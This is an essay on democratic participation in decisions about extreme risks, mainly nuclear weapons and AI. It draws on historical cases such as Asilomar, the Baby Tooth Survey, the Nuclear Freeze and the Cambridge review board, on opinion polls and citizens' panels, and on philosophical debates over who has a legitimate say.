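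Sagan damaged his reputation more by being wrong than by being political. In January 1991 he warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might rise high enough to ruin harvests in South Asia. The wells burned for months, but the smoke stayed low and affected only the region. Sagan admitted the mistake, and opponents of the nuclear winter theory have cited it ever since. AI researchers who name a year for an intelligence explosion run the same risk. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary throughout, which makes their warning less dramatic but will protect their reputations better if progress is slow.

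### When scientists have changed decisions

The biologists of 1974 and 1975 had the most direct influence on decisions because the experiments were their own. They could stop work the same day, without persuading a general or a president. It also helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, that a pause delayed their work by months without threatening their livelihoods, and that NIH could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Most of these conditions also hold for mirror life research, but no single funder could enforce a limit worldwide.

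AI has few of the conditions that helped the biologists agree to a pause and keep to it. Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, so they could meet in one room and reach an agreement, as the biologists did. But a pause would cost them billions of dollars, and a rival in another country could ignore it. They also have no funding agency that could make a pause a condition of its grants. *Pacing the Frontier* appeals to the government, apparently for these reasons, but a government can refuse, as Trump's did when Amodei asked for a slower pace.

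Where officials make the decision, scientists have been most successful when the decision was still open and some of the people making it already wanted their help, as in Congress in 1946. Franck and Szilard had neither advantage in the summer of 1945. Officials had already decided to use the bomb, and the scientists could reach Truman only through people who disagreed with them. Their access to secret information made their warning well informed, but secrecy also prevented them from finding allies. Sagan could speak publicly, but Weinberger could agree with him about nuclear war's effects on the climate and still keep the weapons.

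Self-regulation also has a drawback that can be easy to overlook because the biologists succeeded. The people at Asilomar decided how much risk their neighbours would bear, with hardly any of those neighbours present. Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for this work, soon asked a board of ordinary residents to reconsider the question.

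## How the public takes part

People with no official or expert standing can influence decisions about extreme risks through opinion, pressure and deliberation. They give their opinions in polls, which politicians may ignore, and put pressure on politicians by marching, campaigning and voting. In deliberation, a small group hears evidence, questions witnesses, argues and reports, as the Cambridge residents did after Asilomar. A poll answer given in a few seconds is a poor guide to what the same person would think after months of hearings, although people who want to keep the public out of security policy often cite polls.

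### Would Americans bomb an Iranian city?

American approval of the atomic bombing of Japan fell from 85% in August 1945 to 46% in 2015. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino doubted that Americans' views had really changed, because earlier pollsters had never made people choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of American soldiers.

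In a July 2015 survey, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran had attacked an American warship in the Persian Gulf and Congress had declared war. The president could either send troops on to Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 of them, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to try to end the war.

Sagan and Valentino summarise the results in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power*, a later exchange with critics. When the nuclear strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 56% preferred it to the invasion. In a separate group, who read that conventional bombs would kill the same number, 67% preferred the bombing. The 11-point gap suggests that some people object to nuclear weapons as such, though not very many. *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (Stanford News, 2017) reports that 60% would still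 have approved of the nuclear strike if it killed 2 million civilians. Approving of a strike is weaker than preferring it, so the 60% and the 56% aren't directly comparable. Most supporters of the strike thought the Iranian people were partly to blame because they had not overthrown their government.

Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated Sagan and Valentino's survey experiment with 2,500 Americans. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports that support for killing civilians fell sharply among people shown legal and ethical arguments against it. People also gave more nuanced answers when they could say what they thought instead of choosing between two terrible options. In the ironically titled blog post *Americans are shockingly willing to kill civilians* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019), Carpenter writes that reminding people of the law reversed the majority in favor of conventional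 bombing. She expects real support to be lower than in the original survey because generals and human rights groups would bring up the Geneva Conventions in a real war.

They probably would, but other people would be on television demanding revenge. Sagan and Valentino think their experiment understates the danger, because people reading an invented story don't feel the anger of a country at war. People also seem to hold less firmly to general principles when they are threatened. Inkstick's *Israel and the Nuclear Norm* reports that 85% of Central and Eastern Europeans said in March 2022 that nothing could morally justify using nuclear weapons, but that support for using them was high among Israelis in an experiment when their own security was at risk.

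### Learning about nuclear winter

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Paul Ingram tested whether people would still want to retaliate if they knew about nuclear winter. On 25 January 2023 he surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. In each country, half first answered questions about nuclear winter and looked for a minute at two infographics that used the Rutgers team's famine estimates.

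Everyone then read invented news reports in which Ukraine had fired 40 missiles deep into Russia, and Russia had exploded three Hiroshima-sized nuclear weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Participants said how strongly they supported each of five responses, from a nuclear strike on Russia to a ceasefire ultimatum.

| Supported a nuclear strike on Russia | Without the infographics | With the infographics |
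|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21%) | 131 of 750 (17%) |
| Britain | 157 of 750 (21%) | 135 of 750 (18%) |

Ingram reports that support for a strike fell by 16% in the United States and 13% in Britain. These are shares of the people who would otherwise have supported a strike, so the falls are only about four and three percentage points. He also says his results are statistically significant. On a standard test of the numbers in the table, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the American one about 1 time in 13, and one as big as the British one about 1 time in 7. Neither result would normally count as significant, but the pooled result for the two countries would, at about 1 in 40.

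The infographics probably had an effect, but it was small, and nuclear winter may not explain all of it, because the infographics also showed how many people the explosions themselves would kill. Ingram found larger falls among American Democrats (from 25% to 16%) and British Conservatives (from 33% to 22%), whose parties were in government, but comparing enough subgroups will produce some large differences by chance. According to ScienceAlert, no independent experts had reviewed the report.

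The low support in both groups is more striking. Four in five people didn't want a nuclear strike even before they learned anything, while 78% of Americans and 84% of Britons supported strict global sanctions. They seem much less warlike than Sagan and Valentino's respondents, partly because they had other options. Russia could also retaliate with nuclear weapons, the survey included a warning that a strike might start a wider war, and no American or British soldiers had died.

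### Are officials more careful than the public?

In *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, Logan (2025) ran matching experiments on members of the American public and a group of US military officers and strategists, and found that the officers and strategists were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2024) found in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* that British members of parliament were also more averse to such strikes than British citizens. These findings are some of the best evidence for leaving these decisions to specialists.

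Logan also found that members of the public who knew or cared more about nuclear weapons answered more like the specialists. If knowledge made them cautious, better public information could close part of the gap. But people who already dislike nuclear weapons may read more about them.

Public opinion can also reach officials without their asking for it. In *Atomic responsiveness*, Smetana, Sukin and colleagues (2025) asked 103 British MPs and 826 American and British government employees to imagine that they were their leader's national security adviser. In the scenario, Iran had used chemical weapons against their country's bases and killed about 4,700 troops. Some participants read that 81% of the public would support a nuclear response, and others read that 81% would oppose it.

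| Likely to advise a nuclear strike on Iran | Public opposed | Public in favour |
|---|---|---|
| US government employees | 34% | 57% |
| UK government employees | 26% | 42% |
| British MPs | 19% | 35% |

The result for the MPs fell just short of statistical significance, probably because there were few of them. The government employees worked on policy, but they were recruited through an online survey platform and few are likely to advise a president. Even so, a single invented poll changed the answers of a large share of them. Government employees who saw no poll generally gave answers between those of the groups who saw one, so the public could apparently restrain officials as well as encourage them. When North Korea had already used nuclear weapons, the effect was weaker and was significant only among British government employees.

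### Who do people want to decide?

Thirty years earlier, Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to build American nuclear weapons, paid for a survey that compared the public's views with those of two groups of specialists. The survey ran from June 1993 to March 1994 and is reported in *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994). The researchers telephoned 1,301 randomly chosen Americans and sent printed questionnaires to the specialists. Those who took part were 1,155 members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear weapons policy, and 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos.

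The two groups of specialists did not agree with each other more than with the public, which suggests that technical knowledge did not determine people's views. Most of the public and most of the laboratory staff thought it would be morally right to answer a nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, but only 38% of the union's members did. The public and the laboratory staff were also each split almost evenly over a nuclear strike on a country that had supported nuclear terrorism, with the public in favour by 47% to 44% and the laboratory staff by 44% to 43%.

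The public, however, rated the dangers of making, moving and storing the weapons about as high as the union's members did, while laboratory staff rated them about half as high. Staff knew more about the safeguards, but they were also judging their own work, and the survey can't show which of these explains their lower ratings. The union's members had chosen to join a critical organisation, so they don't represent scientists in general.

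Jenkins-Smith and colleagues asked who should make most decisions about applying advanced technologies such as genetic engineering and nuclear energy. Across all three groups, 55% chose experts, 21% chose the public and 23% were unsure. The union's members were the least willing to leave these decisions to experts, although many were experts themselves.

The question was about technologies rather than war, which limits how far a defender of guardianship can take the answer as permission. Security officials also weren't the experts the public trusted most. For reliable information about nuclear weapons, people ranked university scientists first, groups critical of nuclear weapons second, the Defense Department near the bottom, and Congress last.

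### Opinion on AI

For *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 396 registered American voters and 118 AI researchers in October 2023 about 18 possible harms of AI, from biased hiring to extinction. Voters thought the harms were more likely and more serious than the researchers did, and more of them wanted AI development to slow down. But both groups thought the collapse of civilisation was less likely than economic harm, and more damaging if it happened.

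More than half of the voters and more than half of the researchers surveyed wanted international treaties, international organisations and non-governmental groups to manage the risks. About 26% of voters and 15% of researchers chose the companies. The survey didn't offer a vote or a citizens' assembly as an option. Only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers invited completed it. After adjustment to match the electorate, the voters' answers carried only as much statistical weight as those of about 140 people. The survey reflects early reactions to ChatGPT more than current opinion.

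The Pew Research Center published a much larger comparison in April 2025, based on surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in the second half of 2024. Only 17% of the public expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 56% of the experts. The two groups agreed much more about regulation, as 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

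Respondents can support "regulation" without giving anything up, so a question that mentions a trade-off is more useful. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup's partner in the survey was the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group founded by Eric Schmidt that wants the United States to stay ahead of China, so the wording is unlikely to have favoured delay.

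The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. It found that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. In an NBC News poll of registered voters in early 2026, 57% thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite.

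Polls by organizations with different motives suggest that Americans want AI to develop more cautiously than the companies or the Trump administration do. But Americans aren't necessarily more afraid of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, members of the public put the chance of a major AI disaster by 2050 far lower than the experts did. Many people may want caution because they worry about jobs or privacy, or dislike the companies, and someone worried about jobs may not support the rules that would best prevent extinction.

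### Baby teeth and the test ban

In the 1950s, American and Soviet nuclear tests spread strontium-90, a radioactive substance, over pastures around the world. Cows ate the grass, children drank the milk, and the children's bodies stored the strontium in bones and teeth because it resembles calcium. Officials said the amounts were too small to matter, but nobody had measured strontium levels in many children.

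In December 1958 a group of scientists and other residents of St Louis, Missouri, started asking parents for their children's baby teeth. The physician Louise Reiss ran the project, which became known as the Baby Tooth Survey, and the biologist Barry Commoner had helped found the group. Parents posted each tooth with a card stating when and where the child was born and what milk the child had drunk, and the child received a badge. Families had sent about 320,000 teeth by 1970. The first results, which Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen steadily in children born during the early 1950s.

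In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the movement against nuclear weapons, gives public protest much of the credit in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997). President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, also credited the chemist Linus Pauling and two campaign groups, SANE and Women Strike for Peace. Other historians put more weight on the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev less than a year before.

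Historians can't say how much the teeth contributed. Negotiations had begun before Reiss published anything, and Kennedy already favoured a ban. But the survey gave campaigners evidence that the government didn't control, about something every parent understood. Scientists designed the study and did the chemistry, but they depended on families to supply the teeth.

The treaty also shows how public pressure can solve the part of a problem that people notice. Fallout dropped, and most people stopped protesting once the tests moved underground. But the arms race continued, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before.

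### The Nuclear Freeze

The next big American movement tried to stop the arms race itself. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. The proposed freeze was simple enough to put on a ballot, and that autumn voters backed it in nine of the ten states that held referendums. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in May 1983.

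The US and Soviet governments never agreed to a nuclear freeze. President Reagan argued that a freeze would lock in Soviet advantages and be hard to verify, and the Senate rejected the freeze resolution. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. Many voters who liked the idea evidently cared more about other issues, which is a common problem with relying on elections to control nuclear policy.

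Scholars disagree about how much the movement achieved. Wittner argues in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003) that protest in America and Europe pushed Reagan towards arms control. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, later said the White House had taken the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to the 1984 campaign. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf finds in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) that protest helped get the administration to negotiate. But Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), traces Reagan's softer policy of early 1984 mainly to his own growing fear of an accidental war, and many others give Gorbachev most of the credit for the 1987 treaty.

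The evidence for the movement's influence is strongest on when arms talks began. Reagan's government still distrusted arms control when it opened talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981 and on long-range ones in June 1982, and it was facing large protests at the time. The evidence that protesters determined what the eventual treaties said is much weaker.

### The Cambridge board

The Cambridge Experimentation Review Board is the best American example of ordinary people deciding on a disputed scientific risk. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for moderately dangerous recombinant DNA experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci objected, and the city council held crowded hearings at which Harvard's own biologists contradicted each other. The council asked the university to hold off while the board, made up of residents, studied the risk.

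The city manager appointed a board of eight people who had no stake in the research. The chairman was Daniel Hayes, a former mayor who sold heating oil. The others included a nurse, a nun who worked in hospital administration, a doctor, a structural engineer, a community activist and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher at Tufts University. They spent more than 100 hours on the question, visiting laboratories and hearing scientists on both sides. At one session, they had the scientists question each other in front of the board as if it were a jury.

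In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, including better staff training, checks on whether the modified organisms could survive outside the laboratory, and a city committee to oversee the work. In February the council passed the country's first law on recombinant DNA, based on the board's report.

The residents neither panicked, which many scientists had feared, nor simply did what Harvard wanted. Their precautions turned out to be stricter than most of the work needed, but the local rules gave companies some certainty, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

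This case does not show that any eight people could do the same. The city manager picked the members instead of drawing lots, and they were not a typical sample, since they included a doctor, an engineer and a philosopher. The risk was local, the evidence was public and the city had authority over the laboratory. The board could only advise, but the council had asked for its advice and was ready to act on it.

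### Citizens' panels on AI

Organisers of public deliberation on AI have found it easy enough to recruit participants, but harder to get anyone to act on the results.

In November 2023, while ministers and executives met at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI. Its 11 members, chosen to reflect the wider population, spent several days at public events around the summit and questioned the speakers. They wanted a global body to govern AI and a continuing role for citizens. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond to it.

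Belgium's government organised a larger panel during its presidency of the EU Council. Sixty people chosen by lot met in Brussels for three weekends between February and April 2024. They were hopeful about AI but wanted people to stay in control of it, and they presented their conclusions to Belgian ministers. The panel came too late to influence the most important European decision on AI, because EU negotiators had agreed the main terms of the AI Act in December 2023.

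In October 2023 Meta paid for a deliberative poll, which surveys a representative group before and after its members study and discuss an issue. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran the poll online with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed how chatbots should behave. The share who thought AI had a positive effect rose from about 50% to 54%. The change is small and mildly favorable to Meta, which chose the topic.

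In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit group, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and in 2024 it added a principle about respecting disability rights to the rules for Claude, its commercial model. This is one of the few times a company has changed a leading AI product because of such an exercise. Participants voted on one another's statements but didn't discuss them, so the exercise was closer to a detailed poll than to a jury.

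In 2025 Stanford's lab announced a joint forum on AI agents with companies including Meta, Cohere, Oracle and PayPal. Such forums can improve how companies treat the users of their products. Participants in the four exercises of 2023 and 2024 were not asked whether a company should train or release a dangerous model.

### Is the public more dangerous?

The Iran experiment gives defenders of expert control a good reason to worry about snap judgments in wartime. Several findings suggest that information makes people more cautious, including those on Carpenter and Montgomery's legal reminders, Ingram's infographics and Logan's better-informed citizens. But none of these studies tested months of deliberation, and nobody appears to have put a full citizens' assembly through a simulated nuclear crisis. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that deliberation would make people less willing to bomb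 a city.

A supporter of deterrence could use this evidence to argue that a cautious public is dangerous. In Smetana and colleagues' study, 82% of the American officials thought India likely to retaliate against a Pakistani nuclear attack if the Indian public supported retaliation, but only 61% thought so if the public opposed it. If enemies think that voters would forbid retaliation, they may be less afraid to attack. A similar disagreement arises over AI, where people who fear that China will overtake the United States see slowing down as the risky choice. Deliberation can't remove this objection, because it concerns which policy is dangerous, a question on which officials also disagree.

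### Wording and manipulation

Wording effects are a serious problem for polls, and deliberation can greatly reduce them. In 2004 the political scientist James Druckman published an experiment in which 580 people answered puzzles similar to Kahneman and Tversky's flu problem. Wording strongly affected people who answered alone. It had much less effect, and sometimes none, on people who also saw the opposite wording, or who discussed the problem in a group whose members had seen different versions. Discussion helped less when everyone in the group had seen the same version.

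A committee of security officials who share the same training and briefing papers has fewer ways of describing the problem than a mixed group of citizens, which puts it at a disadvantage in at least this respect. Officials can invite people who describe the problem differently, but secrecy limits whom they can invite.

Manipulation is harder to deal with. Reagan suggested in 1982 that foreign agents were behind some of the freeze movement. The FBI reported the next year that the Soviet Union had tried to influence the movement but did not control it. An assembly is instead vulnerable to its organisers, who choose the question, the witnesses and the reading. Cambridge let opponents question each other in front of the board, which makes a one-sided presentation easier to spot. Meta's forum gave participants no comparable power over the agenda.

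Officials can also be manipulated, and fewer people are in a position to notice. Groves held back Szilard's petition in 1945, and an invented poll shifted the views of officials in a study by Smetana and colleagues by 16 to 23 percentage points. Outsiders who suspect that an assembly heard biased evidence can look up the list of witnesses, but if they suspect the same of a secret briefing, they may have to wait decades for the archives to open.

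Deliberation helps only the people who take part in it. Sixty Belgians may have learned to see through a slanted question, but millions of others did not attend, and they still vote and answer polls. A government that adopted the panel's advice would have to persuade them too. Cambridge made this easier by holding hearings in public and leaving the final vote to councillors whom residents could remove.

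## Who counts as a legitimate voice

The Cambridge board could judge Harvard's laboratory because everyone knew whose city it was. A nuclear war or an AI catastrophe could harm people anywhere, so it is much less obvious who belongs on the board. People who want a say usually appeal to one of four grounds:

- **Being affected:** the decision could change or end their lives.
- **Expertise:** they know something that the people deciding need to know.
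- **Suffering:** they have already lived through the harm.
- **Accountability:** they must answer for the result to people who can punish or remove them.

A good claim to a voice in security policy may entitle someone only to testify, which means presenting evidence and opinions to decision-makers. A stronger entitlement requires decision-makers to reply with reasons. The strongest is a vote or a veto. Debates about participation often make little progress because one side is defending a right to testify while the other is attacking a right of veto.

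### Being affected

According to the affected-interests principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Democratically Binding*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2011) defends a very broad version, which gives a say to everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda.

He includes merely possible decisions to avoid circular reasoning about who should vote. Suppose a government must choose between a plan that endangers only Norway and one that endangers only Japan. If only people affected by the chosen plan could vote, whether Norwegians or Japanese people should vote would depend on which plan won, which would depend on who voted. He therefore counts everyone whom any option might affect.

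The main objection is that this seems to require a world electorate. Goodin accepts that it does, at least in an ideal world, but grants that this may be politically impossible and even undesirable while people care so little about strangers. He isn't troubled by giving votes to people with nothing at stake, because he assumes they would vote at random and make no difference. But random votes can change a close result. If 1 million affected people split 505,000 to 495,000 and 8 billion others vote at random, the random votes would reverse the affected people's choice nearly half the time. This hardly matters for extreme risks, since they affect almost everyone.

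Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice*, tries to keep the electorate smaller by counting only essential interests, those that people need to develop their abilities and govern their own lives. This deals with an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects all of them, but none of them should get a vote on it. The restriction doesn't help with extreme risks, because billions of people have an interest in not starving as a result of somebody else's war, and that interest is about as essential as any can be.

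A world vote may be more practical than it sounds. In *SETI and Democracy*, Hatfield and Trueblood (2020) discuss who should decide whether to answer a message from aliens, another decision made on everyone's behalf. They point out that about 615 million people voted in India's 2019 election. But China and Russia don't hold free elections, and whoever wrote the question would have a lot of power over the result.

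Goodin's own solution, in a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination*, edited by Fung and Gray (2024), is more modest. He wants a higher tier of elected government that deals only with matters crossing borders, in which everyone affected would have one vote. He argues that national borders used to be a fair guide to who should vote together, because neighbours dealt with one another more often and more deeply than with distant people, but that governments and markets can now affect people far away.

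Goodin thinks equal votes are fair in a body that decides many different matters, because a person with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. That reasoning wouldn't work for an assembly with a single subject. On nuclear weapons alone, a Ukrainian and a New Zealander would have equal votes, although the Ukrainian has much more to lose if the assembly is wrong about deterrence. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö considers giving people influence in proportion to their stakes, which he thinks fits best if democracy is a way of adding up interests. But somebody would have to measure the stakes, and Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their own.

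### Being subject to the law

A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to the people whom a law binds. It would leave out most of the people at risk from nuclear weapons, because the rules on using those weapons don't bind them. A Kenyan farmer could starve after a nuclear war between Russia and the United States without being subject to either country's rules.

The rule is broader than it looks, though. Many states claim the right to punish foreigners for acts abroad, such as forging the state's currency or planning terrorism, and Goodin concludes that foreigners should therefore have a vote on at least these laws. In a newer example from AI policy, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, applying a rule directly to people who had no vote in the United States. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius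 (2024) think the rule works best as one part of the affected-interests principle, since being bound by a law is one way of being affected.

### Expertise

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, argue that participation in technical decisions can be too wide as well as too narrow. They accept that people outside official science often have useful knowledge, but criticise other scholars who showed this for never saying where participation should end. They propose that expertise should entitle people to join the technical argument, while citizenship or a stake in the outcome should entitle them to join the political choice.

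Collins and Evans don't think a degree settles who is an expert. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that sheep farmers there knew a great deal about their animals and how rainwater moved on the hills. The farmers had worked near a nuclear plant for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans count these farmers as experts, and count scientists who speak outside their own specialism as ordinary citizens.

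Outsiders can also learn enough to follow the technical argument. Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, until he could argue with the director of a major project about the sources of noise in its detectors. He calls this ability interactional expertise. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) conjecture that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle discuss their field as fluently as they do. If so, a legislator or a journalist could learn to judge experts' arguments about missiles or AI models. But this fluency may have a drawback. Carol Cohn spent a year among nuclear strategists and found it harder to say what worried her once she had learned their language.

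The main objection to claims of expertise is that people may know who the real experts were only after a dispute is over. Collins and Evans reply that governments can't wait that long and must choose their experts sooner. That is true, but Collins and Evans admit they have little to say about which fields deserve to be heard. They exclude astrology, however skilled the astrologer. It is much less clear how they would treat theories of deterrence, which some physicists regard as mostly guesswork and Keith Payne regards as informed guesswork.

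Sheila Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, objected that the public needs to challenge the questions officials put to experts, as well as supply knowledge the experts lack. This matters in nuclear policy because a panel asked how to make retaliation more reliable won't consider whether retaliation is ever right.

### Suffering and accountability

People who have suffered a harm know things about it that nobody else does, and a government that harmed them owes them a hearing. But living through a disaster doesn't teach anyone how to prevent the next one. Existential risks pose a further problem because nobody can have survived human extinction. If governments listened mainly to victims, they would prepare best for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.

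Accountability gives an elected minister a different claim to speak for other people, which is that they can remove her. Goodin (2010), in *Global democracy*, points out that Britain's Reform Acts, which widened the right to vote, came very late in its democratisation, long after rulers first had to answer to a few people. Supporters of global democracy, by contrast, often start with a vote for everyone. The main objection to accountability as a ground for legitimacy is that it protects only the people who can remove the official, so a president who is fully accountable to Americans can still starve Kenyans.

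Most people who claim a voice have more than one ground for it:

| | Affected? | Expert? | Suffered the harm? | Accountable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb and test survivors | Yes | On what the bomb does | Yes | Only if they represent an organisation |
| Governments without nuclear weapons | Yes | Some of their scientists | A few, from tests | To their citizens, where elections are free |
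| People not yet born | Yes, if they come to exist | No | No | No |
| AI executives and staff | Yes | On their own models | No | Mostly to owners and employers |
| Foreign publics, on one country's AI policy | Yes | Some people | Not from an extreme event | No |

Everyone in the table is affected, so a government can't use that criterion to choose its witnesses. Expertise and suffering are much better criteria, because experts and people who have suffered know something that others don't. Being affected is a better reason to be given an explanation than to be called as a witness. A government that exposes people to a risk of death owes them an explanation, even when there are far too many of them to testify.

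### Survivors and people near test sites

In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told a Senate committee that doctors considered death from radiation "a very pleasant way to die". Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, known in Japan as hibakusha, knew this was false. American occupation censors restricted what they could publish about it until 1949.

Doctors now agree with the survivors, whose testimony corrected an official account. In a December 2026 statement, the campaign group International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War said that in radiation sickness the bone marrow fails, the immune system collapses, and people die over days or weeks. The group also reported that the bomb destroyed 42 of Hiroshima's 45 hospitals.

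Long experience has given people near nuclear test sites, like the Cumbrian farmers, reason to distrust official assurances. In 1954 fallout from an American hydrogen bomb reached Rongelap, one of the Marshall Islands. Officials moved the islanders away and told them in 1957 that they could safely return. Many later developed thyroid disease. In 1985 the whole community left again, on a Greenpeace ship, because they no longer believed that the island was safe.

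Survivors have less authority on policy, because their evidence shows how bad a nuclear war would be but not which policy makes one less likely. Kati Juva, the Finnish neurologist who delivered the IPPNW statement, argued that when medicine has no cure, prevention is the only option. Supporters of deterrence would agree, since they believe their weapons prevent nuclear war. Survivors are also dying, and by March 2025 Japan had fewer than 100,000 who were officially recognised, with an average age of 86.

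Victims have found it easier to testify than to get an answer to their claims. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. In 2014 the islands' government took all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate disarmament. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the court's jurisdiction in such cases. In 2016 the court dismissed all three cases without considering whether the claims were right, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the islands filed them. The judges split eight to eight in the case against Britain, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

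A right to petition is supposed to guarantee at least a hearing. *Listen up! In defence of a robust right to petition* (2025) notes that few political rights are as old or as widespread, yet philosophers have rarely asked what this right should contain. In 1945, General Leslie Groves kept Leo Szilard's petition on the atomic bomb from reaching the president, which suggests that the right should at least include a duty to deliver petitions and reply to them.

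### States without nuclear weapons

Governments without nuclear weapons began to organise around this kind of evidence in 2013. Norway, Mexico and Austria held three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, at which doctors, climate scientists and survivors testified. Attendance grew from 127 countries in Oslo to 158 in Vienna in December 2014. The five nuclear states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises stayed away from the first two, and only Britain and the United States came to the third.

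The conferences led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a United Nations conference adopted in July 2017 by 122 votes to 1. It bans developing, testing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. It also requires its members to help victims. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* mentions this requirement among the treaty's novelties. The duty falls first on the country where the victims live. Kazakhstan and Kiribati have joined, so they must help people harmed by Soviet, British and American tests, while the three governments that ran the tests have no duty under the treaty.

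The first review conference of the nuclear weapons ban treaty met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) reports that the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972. Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that nuclear weapons "do not make us safer", according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026).

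An Associated Press report on WPXI's website says that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference. The treaty's 75 members attended, along with 26 countries that had signed but not ratified it and 46 observers. They agreed on a programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but postponed a trust fund. They also called on the absent nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control, because AI in warning and command systems could add to the danger.

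Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. Britain had opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law that week. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and Polynesians had been pressing these governments for decades.

Critics usually say the treaty binds only countries that don't have nuclear weapons. Its supporters reply that it makes the weapons less respectable, as the 1997 landmine ban did for landmines, even in some countries that never joined. But in 2025 five European members of the landmine ban, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave it because they feared Russia. This suggests that such a norm is weakest when countries feel most threatened, which is also when they are most likely to want nuclear weapons.

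The treaty's members also do not necessarily speak for humanity. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as Indonesia, with more than 280 million. The nine nuclear-armed states have about 3.8 billion people, or 46% of the world's population. A world referendum might support a ban, but the number of governments that have joined the treaty does not show that it would.

### The duty of defence

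When negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons opened in March 2017, the American ambassador, Nikki Haley, stood outside the hall with diplomats from about 20 countries to explain why they weren't taking part. She said she would love a world without nuclear weapons, but a government couldn't protect its people by giving them up while North Korea kept its own. When the conference adopted the treaty, Britain, France and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join.

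Their argument depends on accountability. A government has a duty to defend its citizens, who will blame it if it fails. Countries that have no such enemies, or that rely on someone else to deter them, can vote for disarmament without bearing the consequences. This view has some legal support. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but couldn't decide whether it would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake.

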